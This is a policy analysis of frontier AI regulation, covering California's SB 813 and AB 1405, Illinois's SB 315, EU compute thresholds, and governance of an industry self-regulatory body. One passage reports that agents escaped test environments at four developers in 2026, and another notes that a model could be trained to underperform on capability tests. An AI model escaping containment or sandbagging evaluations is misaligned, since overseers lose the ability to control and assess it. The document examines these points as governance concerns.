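California's SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that most descriptions written before September 2026 do not match the law. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025). On 26 March he replaced that text with a plan for private organisations to certify AI models.

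Under the March plan, the state's Attorney General would designate at least one such organisation for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could refuse an applicant's plan but not change it. A developer with a certified model would get an affirmative defence, meaning it could defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that the model had a valid certificate at the time. The defence would fail only if the developer had caused the harm intentionally. Ball's similar proposal was stricter, since a reckless or grossly negligent developer would lose its protection.

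The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, warned that companies take less care when nobody can sue them, and that injured people would have to bear the losses. It also criticised the safeguards against industry influence. The private organisations would audit their own independence, and the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of these organisations. The state Chamber of Commerce and a consumer lawyers' association, which usually disagree about liability laws, both opposed the bill.

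Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* show that legislators then weakened the protection. A certificate would have created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The bill still stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection, and expected similar bills in other states.

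By June 2026 the bill had no such protection and would have created a state commission to write the standards. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had two of its seven seats. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. It pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. But Europe had just postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because such bodies were slow.

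Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it contains neither the commission nor the liability shield. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, but the website's summary still described the commission a week after the signing.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body in charge | Attorney General | New seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency, which already exists |
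| Who chooses the tests | The private organisation, in a plan the state could not change | The commission writes a minimum and an advanced standard for auditors to apply | The private organisation proposes its methods; the agency sets the criteria for designating it |
| Effect in a lawsuit over harm | A defence to the claim, except for intentional misconduct | No special protection | A court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |
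| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

The signed law calls the private assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for designating them and its procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also convene working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Developers are therefore guaranteed a place in the discussions but have no vote on the agency's decision. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding, and may leave out trade secrets and security information.

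A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An IVO would still have a reason to please its customers, like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. In a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic has suggested that the government or a pooled fund pay evaluators instead, so that none of them relies financially on the developer under review.

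The law gives developers little immediate reason to hire an IVO. A favorable audit might help a developer in court or reassure customers, but an unfavorable one could help a plaintiff. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the California framework as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. If she is right, the framework's main use will be to build a supply of competent assessors for a later law that requires developers to hire them.

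### Who audits the auditors

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, they may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

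Legislators loosened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there, but only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore apply the week after signing a favorable report.

AB 1405 also relies on private rules. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence requirements by following their existing professional rules, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private association. If an accountant breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates.

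California requires no audits under either its frontier AI law or its companion chatbot law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier draft also required an annual outside audit, and the chatbot law lost a similar requirement before it passed. In a letter on AB 1405, industry groups argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and lacked common standards and enough resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was this lack of an established auditing framework, not a lack of interest.

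The Illinois legislature voted to require outside audits of large AI developers without waiting for the auditing profession to develop. It passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The bill covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Like the California act of 2025, it requires them to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It adds a yearly audit by an outside firm, which must have access to all the material it reasonably needs.

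The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If the industry groups are right about the state of AI auditing, the first auditors will have to work out much of what that means themselves, and two firms could reach different conclusions about the same developer. Each developer also writes the framework it is audited against, a weakness shared by the first stage of Google's FARO plan.

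### What the laws delegate and what they keep

The European and American measures differ in how much they ask of developers, but they divide the work in a similar way.

| Measure | What people outside government decide | What the state decides | What a developer risks by ignoring the private rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote the commitments; each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk | Which models the duties cover, whether the code is adequate, and fines | It must prove by other means that it complies with the Act |
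| EU harmonised standards | Standards committees write the technical requirements | Which uses are high-risk, whether to recognise a standard, and fines | It loses the presumption of conformity and may need an outside assessor |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | IVOs propose their own tests and methods; auditors check compliance | Who may act as an IVO or auditor, and when to remove them | Nothing under these two laws |
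| Illinois's SB 315 | Each developer writes its framework; an outside auditor checks compliance | Which developers the law covers, the duty to hire an auditor, and what the audit report must contain | The auditor reports the breach, and the Attorney General can read the report |

Under these measures, private bodies mostly choose methods. None of the measures lets them decide which developers the law covers, fine a developer or forbid a release. Choosing methods is still a considerable power for frontier models, because a test that misses a dangerous ability will make the model look safe. The European Commission can refuse to recognise a weak standard. California's agency can refuse to designate an IVO with weak methods, but developers can release their models without hiring any IVO.

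### Should a federal scheme override the state laws?

OpenAI's blueprint and the Obernolte draft would both override state laws on frontier AI, so that developers would follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Congress has so far been unwilling to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California passed its two auditing laws the following year.

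The people behind the California laws say they want federal rules too. Newsom called for national regulation when he signed them. Sen. Jerry McNerney says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. OpenAI said the same day that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but that California could help establish the rules for a national system. The disagreement is about whether state laws should remain in force, and how much a federal law would have to require before it replaced them.

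The Obernolte draft would require more auditing than either state does. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, CAISI would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to engage one twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Judging adequacy would fill the main gap in Illinois's audit, so the public would lose little by giving up the Illinois requirement if Congress passed the whole draft. But if Congress passed the override of state law without the audits, developers would have no audit duty at all. Opponents of an override therefore have good reason to insist that it stay tied to the audits.

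The strongest practical argument for an override is that developers might otherwise face many conflicting audits, though there is little sign of this so far. Illinois's bill largely copies California's 2025 law, and SB 813 requires the state agency to accept audits made for similar rules elsewhere, as far as practicable. The argument would be stronger if states began setting their own conditions for releasing a model. Developers would probably follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so people in other states would live under a rule their own legislators had never voted on.

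Even a temporary override could also disrupt California's plans. The state's criteria for IVOs are due in 2028 and its register of auditors in 2029. If the three years in the Obernolte draft began in early 2027, an override broad enough to reach those laws could suspend them until early 2030, after both deadlines had passed.

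## Who decides which developers and models the rules cover?

Some of the American proposals would let an industry body decide which developers the rules cover, a decision that the European and state laws leave to legislators and public agencies. Companies have good reason to want this power, because the decision determines who pays, who is tested and, in a membership body, who votes. A developer that isn't covered saves money, but if it later grows enough to be covered, it will have to follow rules that its competitors wrote. Thomas warns that established developers would therefore have an interest in drawing the boundary where it suits them.

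Any threshold will also look arbitrary to the companies just above it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds divide companies sharply even though most risks rise gradually. It treats thresholds as compromises, because regulators worry about dangerous abilities but can measure computing power and money much more easily.

### Compute, money and ability

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 act uses 10^26. Thomas would use the same figure, and Google accepts it as a placeholder. The tenfold difference considerably changes how many companies the rules cover. In July 2026 Thomas counted only a handful of models on the market above 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

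A major advantage of using compute to decide which models are covered is that developers know it early. A large training run takes months to plan, and the developer has to reserve the chips before it starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate a model's training compute before training begins. A developer that expects to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly long before anyone can test the model. A compute threshold also keeps the regulator's workload small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

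Money is easier to audit than compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, and Illinois's SB 315 uses one of $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test can cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold anything.

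These tests spare universities and small companies, but they are a better measure of whether a developer can afford compliance than of how dangerous its models are. A group with little income could publish a powerful open-weight model and stay outside the rules. A revenue test also needs accounting rules to determine, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. Thomas would rather include startups that develop new frontier models, so that the industry body represents their interests. He thinks taking part costs a trivial amount compared with training such a model.

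The FRONTIER Act would make the boundary less abrupt by using several tiers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. A company just over a threshold would then face a smaller added burden, so companies would have less reason to fight over exactly where each threshold lies.

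A capability test directly measures what a model can do. Google wants to promptly replace the 10^26 figure with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would classify a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain benchmark scores, and would exempt all other models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, takes a similar approach in her October framework. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm.

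Rules that depend on benchmark results are hard to apply because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it. Until a model is released, only its developer can run the benchmarks or let others do so. A developer that wants to avoid the rules could decline to run the tests, or train the model to do badly on them. It works better to use compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which further duties apply.

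European law already combines a compute threshold with case-by-case judgment to some extent. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can seek an exemption by using actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

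Rule-makers must also choose whether to measure a model against its rivals or against a fixed level of danger. The EU compares models with "the most advanced", and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A model could therefore drop out of the class because its rivals improved, even though it could help someone write malware as well as before. Google's test is fixed, so it better suits a body concerned with catastrophic risk. But it would cover more developers every year, including small ones, as dangerous abilities became cheaper to produce. Hassabis would keep updating his benchmarks to match progress, which suggests a rising standard.

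| Test | Where it appears | Can a developer apply it before training ends? | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Yes, by estimate | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's 2025 act; Thomas; Google, as a placeholder | Yes, by estimate | The same models, and many larger ones |
| Revenue or spending | Illinois's SB 315; Anthropic's framework, alongside model size | Yes, from its accounts | Developers with little money, especially of open-weight models |
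| Capability | Hassabis; Google, in the longer term | Only by forecast | Models that nobody tests, or that do badly on purpose |

### Counting to 10^26

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the model. The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only those.

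A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens, uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. This is almost ten times the European threshold but 4 per cent below the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer then improves the model with further training that uses another 10 per cent, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total becomes 1.056 × 10^26. The model then exceeds the American threshold only if the rule counts the later training.

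Under the European guidelines, everything the developer does to a model after the main training run belongs to the same model. A developer should generally count all compute that adds to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training separate models that score the main model's answers.

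A developer also need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. But a developer slightly above the compute threshold might get below it by publishing a synthetic dataset.

Neither Thomas nor Google sets out counting rules of this kind. Under their proposals, the developer in the example could honestly report either 9.6 × 10^25 or 1.056 × 10^26. Whoever writes the counting rules can therefore change which developers and models are covered without changing the threshold, and few people outside the industry would notice. If the supervisor controls the threshold, it should also control the counting rules.

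Measurement error makes the problem worse. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The true total for a model reported at 9.6 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That range is much wider than the 10 per cent that decides the example. A supervisor could cover every model whose true total might exceed 10^26, but this would lower the working threshold to a reported figure of about 7.7 × 10^25.

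Deciding which developer the rules cover is harder when a different company does the later training. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large.

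This seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and a second company adds 10 per cent, the total is 1.045 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Yet neither company clearly has to notify the Commission, because the first stopped below the threshold and the second added well under a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative, but it would first have to find out about it.

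### What training compute leaves out

A developer can improve a model's results without further training by using more compute each time the model answers a question. This inference compute lets the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that it is not covered by the European threshold, the revoked American order or Britain's emerging rules. Ansari suggests that a task that would take 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 for a model that reasons at length.

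*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would include inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. That is sensible, but it would be awkward to use the same measure to decide who is covered. The amount of inference compute depends on what customers ask for and how much they pay, so a developer cannot know it before release, and the same model could be covered for one customer but not for another. It would be simpler to leave inference compute out of the threshold and let testers run the model with plenty of it. Models below the threshold would still escape those tests, so the supervisor would also need the power to designate such models as covered.

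Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability. Suppose it has 3 × 10^10 parameters and learns from 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold, even if training the large model took more than 10^26 FLOP. The European guidelines do not require the developer to count the compute used to train the large model, but they do require it to count the compute used to generate private training data. That requirement makes distillation a less effective way to avoid the threshold, but it may not be enough to stop the practice.

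Training methods also improve. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, and an unchanged American threshold would miss the new model. As chips become cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models would also cross the threshold. Raising it would exempt them but miss even more of the dangerous models trained with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

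The strongest criticism is of using compute as the only test. Ansari himself would keep training compute as a first filter, because it still identifies most of the models that deserve a closer look. A developer that wants to build the best model will probably use a lot of compute as well as every clever method it knows. Followers are more likely to evade the filter, since they can copy an ability that another developer has already paid to discover.

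Many rules apply only when a developer puts a model on the market, so they can miss models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission treats internal use as a release if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps its developer with AI research might not meet either condition. Hassabis's plan centres on tests before release. Thomas would make any company that maintains a model above 10^26 FLOP a member, and would require models for internal use to pass safety tests too.

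Thomas's approach fits the events of 2026 better. Agents got out of test environments at four leading developers before or apart from any release to customers, so a rule that takes effect at release would have come too late. But the approach is harder to enforce, because customers and journalists cannot examine a model that the company never releases.

### What outsiders can check

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German magazine article, notes that figures for such models rest on estimates. Outsiders can estimate compute more accurately for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the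 formula then implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Outsiders cannot determine the token count from the weights, so they depend on the developer for it.

The other way to estimate compute is from the hardware. The European guidelines multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days if they ran at 50 per cent of that peak. At 40 per cent, they would perform 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time and stay under the threshold. A journalist might learn how many chips a company has bought, but probably not how efficiently it used them on a particular model.

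Outsiders can therefore say with some confidence that a model used far more or far less than 10^26 FLOP, but they cannot settle a close case such as 9.6 × 10^25. In Europe, the developer must give the Commission its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. An American industry body would need similar access, and its own staff would have to check the estimates, since developers would not want competitors to see their training records.

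A supervisor also has to find developers that never report. Cloud companies could help, because they know which customers rent large numbers of chips for long periods. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud companies identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify account holders, and keep records for the government. These proposals would miss developers that own their data centres, but smaller developers are more likely to rent, and the owners tend to be the largest companies, which the supervisor already knows about.

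### Who may move the line

In Europe, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a full new legislative process. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Under *Recital 111*, it should also consult scientists, industry and civil society. Developers can argue for a change but have no vote on it.

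Commercial interests have still entered the debate, even though developers have no vote. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. There were also technical reasons to change the threshold, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a change. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a new threshold had been chosen for technical reasons or to help national companies.

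So far the Commission has not acted on either. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, but it put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi found that in April it had still not committed to an update. The Commission can change the threshold more easily than a legislature could, but it has left a figure from 2023 in place for about three years. A supervisor that controls the threshold should probably have a fixed date by which it must either change the figure or explain why not.

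Thomas would make the American supervisor solely responsible for updating the threshold and eventually replacing it with a capability test, though the SRO could offer expert advice. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Giving the supervisor this control is the best protection against SRO members who want to redraw the boundary, because they would have to persuade an agency in which they have no seats.

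Letting a government supervisor designate which companies the rules cover exposes that decision to politics. Thomas accepts that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies, so any supervisor will follow the party in power. A president could press the supervisor to designate a company he disliked or overlook one he favored. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the R Street Institute, a think tank, described export controls as "a standing policy tool" usable against any inconvenient company, according to TechCentral. A power to designate companies one at a time could be used the same way. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for designation, requiring published reasons and letting companies appeal to a court.

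Google leaves open whether NIST or the industry body would write the capability test. NIST is a public agency where Google has no vote, but NIST has no regulatory power, so another agency would have to enforce its definition. If the industry body wrote the test, the current frontier developers would have representatives on the board that defined "frontier".

Hassabis would have the body itself set the benchmarks. Its board would include independent technical experts, and it would eventually create its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. But he does not say that a government agency would have to approve the benchmarks or the scores that count as frontier-class. He also suggests updating the body's safety tests every quarter initially. If the frontier benchmarks changed as often, the rules' coverage could change four times a year, and a supervisor would have little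 time to check which members each change favored.

Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label because it carries prestige. This may be true while testing is voluntary. Once a failed test can keep a model off the American market, a company near the boundary might prefer to avoid the label.

| Who moves the line | How developers could influence it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, by delegated act | Consultation and lobbying, directly or through national governments | It can leave an outdated figure in place |
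| The supervisor (Thomas) | Expert advice through the SRO | The president controls the agency |
| NIST (Google's first option) | Technical advice and lobbying | Another agency must enforce the definition |
| The industry body (Google's other option; Hassabis) | Representatives on the board, and a part in designing the tests | Members help decide whether the rules cover them and their rivals |

The industry body can contribute its expertise without making the final decision. It could develop benchmarks, run them and report the results, while the supervisor decided which score brought a developer under the rules. Changes that affected coverage would take a little longer because the supervisor would have to approve them, but the body could keep improving its other tests without approval.

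### Open-weight models

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are closing in on frontier abilities, according to TechCentral, and Zhipu published the weights of its latest model. This makes the choice of test more important. If the rules cover only the best models, an open-weight model that always stays slightly behind will never fall under them, even though it will eventually gain each dangerous ability and anyone will be able to download it. A fixed capability test would cover such a model once it reached the dangerous level, however capable the leading models were by then.

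European law exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. These developers need not keep the usual technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large customers to obtain separate permission, though it may include reasonable safety restrictions.

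A duty on the developer works only if the developer cares about access to the market. Thomas assumes that foreign open-weight developers will not, so he would regulate the American businesses that offer their models. Companies could deploy only models on a public registry. The supervisor would test models for the registry at public expense, so that each deployer would not have to repeat the tests. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a new test. Each deployer would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards or increased its dangerous abilities.

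The supervisor, not the SRO, would run the registry and write these rules. This makes sense because free models compete directly with the products of the SRO's members, who would be tempted to keep the registry short. Delays or underfunding would also keep it short, even if nobody intended that. It would help to set a deadline for each test and have the supervisor publish an explanation if it missed one.

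Altered versions of models would be the registry's hardest problem. Businesses often adapt open-weight models with their own data, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A deployer could accidentally weaken a safeguard and sign its declaration in good faith. Testing every adapted version would be expensive, but without any such tests the registry would cover only models that few businesses use. The supervisor might require new tests only for certain changes, such as training on biological data.

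Even a good registry would reach only those who deploy models openly. Thomas acknowledges that the rules would cover businesses better than individuals, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but less so for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a criminal can download an uncleared model and run it on private hardware.

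Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about controls on model use in general. He examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and found that major providers already use the basic technology for fifteen, but that none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring by cloud hosts also reduces privacy, since checking individual requests reveals much more about users than recording who rents chips for a training run. Rules for hosts can make misuse of open-weight models less convenient, but the best chance to prevent it is before the developer publishes the weights.

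### Foreign developers

Hassabis would apply the same rules to frontier models from every country, but he does not explain how an American body would make a Chinese company submit its model. Thomas would again put the duty on intermediaries. Cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers could not offer a foreign closed-weight model until the SRO had certified the American version. A developer that wanted American business customers would then have to cooperate, even if American courts could not reach it.

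The EU already does something similar. A foreign developer must appoint a European representative before it puts a model on the market. According to the European Commission, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, that company takes on the developer's duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that it has found a breach. But the requests show that a public regulator can at least question foreign developers without making them join an industry body.

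Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's requirements but would have no votes or board seats. He argues that their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

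That reasoning is strong for China but weaker for companies from allied countries, such as France's Mistral. It also leaves a conflict of interest, because the SRO would decide whether a foreign product could enter the market while some of its board members came from that product's American competitors. Thomas puts the supervisor in charge of open-weight models but leaves foreign closed-weight models to the SRO, although SRO members have a commercial interest in excluding both. The supervisor could take over certification of foreign models, or at least hear appeals quickly. Europe has been more generous to outsiders, letting American developers join the discussions of its code of practice.

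Thomas and Google both hope that countries will eventually accept each other's approvals. Thomas would have each country test its own developers' models. This would spare companies repeated tests, avoid sending secret models abroad, and leave the testing to the governments with the best access to each developer.

For reciprocity to work, countries would need similar rules on coverage as well as similar tests. Europe applies its full set of duties to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but an American body with a 10^26 threshold would not test that model, so Europe would have no American approval to recognize. Countries would also have to trust one another not to be lenient with their own companies, and the French and German campaign to raise the European threshold suggests why that trust might be lacking. Allies could perhaps manage this with shared tests and occasional visits by each other's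 inspectors. An agreement with China would be much harder, because its leading laboratories favor publishing their weights. TechCentral reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes security comes from broad access to models, so he and an American tester might disagree about whether to withhold a dangerous model at all.

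## Who votes on the rules, and how are the votes counted?

Developers that fall under the rules can vote directly on each proposed standard, as American electricity companies do on the rules that keep the power grid stable. Or they can elect some members of a board that votes on rules and on disputes with particular companies, as stockbrokers do at FINRA. The electricity companies' body uses both methods, with its members voting on a standard before its board does.

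A company voting on a standard can vote for whatever suits it, while a board member has to make many decisions with the same colleagues, some from outside the industry, and hears from the body's own staff. But because a board has few seats, it matters a lot who fills them.

### How stockbrokers and electricity companies vote

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. FINRA also reportedly reserves some industry seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, which would stop the biggest brokers from taking them all. If the 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors for a majority.

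The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private body that writes grid standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its members vote in ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), each segment has equal weight, no two interests may dominate the process, and no single interest may defeat a proposal. Without the segments, hundreds of transmission owners could outvote everyone else.

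Members who want to vote on a standard join its ballot pool. At least three quarters of the pool must return a ballot, even if only to abstain, and the standard needs two thirds of the weighted vote:

approval = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Here f is the share of a segment's yes and no votes that are yes, and w is the segment's weight. A segment with ten or more such votes has a weight of 1. With fewer than ten, each vote adds 0.1, so four votes give a weight of 0.4. The calculation excludes any segment in which nobody votes yes or no.

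NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) works through two invented ballots. In one, 346 members vote yes and 116 vote no, which is 75 per cent support by headcount. The weighted result is 5.491 ÷ 8, or 68.6 per cent, just enough to pass. It is lower partly because the 240 transmission owners together carry no more weight than the 17 generators, ten of whom vote no.

The other ballot shows a weakness in the quorum rule, which lets members block a standard by not voting even when they lack the votes to defeat it. The standard gets 83 per cent of the weighted vote but fails because only 177 of the 275 members in the pool return a ballot. Of the 98 who don't, 75 are transmission owners. If those 75 had voted no, the ballot would have had a quorum and the standard would have passed with 74 per cent.

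An AI body could count its quorum by segment, so that one group could not break it by staying away. Under rules that FERC (2009) reviewed, the regional electricity body for Texas needed representatives from at least six of its eight segments for a quorum.

### Eight developers, three ways to count

Suppose an AI industry body has eight developers, with 30, 25, 20, 10, 5, 4, 3 and 3 per cent of their total training compute. If votes are proportional to compute and a rule needs 67 per cent, the largest three can pass it alone because they hold 75 per cent. Any group with more than 33 per cent can block a rule, so the largest developer needs only one ally with at least 4 per cent to do so.

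A developer's share of the votes is also a poor guide to its influence. Of the 255 possible groups of these developers, 63 have enough votes to pass a rule. The developer with 20 per cent of the votes is essential to 27 of those groups, and the developer with 10 per cent is essential to 25, so the larger one's additional votes give it very little extra influence. Each of the two smallest developers is essential to only five groups.

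Weighting votes by compute has some justification, since the largest developers probably pay most of the costs and build most of the models that need testing. But it gives control to the companies that the rules most need to restrain, and a developer could gain votes by training larger models. The way compute is counted would then affect the outcome of votes as well as which developers the rules cover.

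If each developer has one vote and a rule needs a two-thirds majority, six of the eight must support it, and any three can block it. The smallest three have 10 per cent of the compute between them, yet they could stop a rule that all the others supported. The largest three could still block a rule but could no longer pass one alone. The number of combinations of developers with enough votes to pass a rule would fall from 63 to 37, so the body would probably find it harder to agree.

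A NERC-style ballot would give outsiders a vote. Suppose there are four other segments, each with at least ten voters: cloud providers, businesses that use AI, independent researchers and auditors, and consumer groups. The eight developers' votes would have a combined weight of 0.8 out of 4.8, and a rule would need two thirds of the total, or 3.2, to pass.

- If all eight developers vote no, the others need average approval of 3.2 ÷ 4 = 80 per cent.
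- If all eight vote yes, the others need (3.2 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = 60 per cent.

Each developer that switches from yes to no raises the approval needed elsewhere by 2.5 percentage points. The developers can therefore influence the result, but they cannot pass a rule alone or automatically block one.

This protection works only if the other segments are independent of the developers. Suppose all the developers vote no and persuade 80 per cent of the business users to join them. The business users then contribute only 0.2 in favor, and the rule can pass only if the remaining three segments vote yes unanimously. If two full segments voted no, the rule would fail however the others voted. With NERC's ten segments, a rule could pass with two full segments opposed if support in the other eight averaged 83 per cent.

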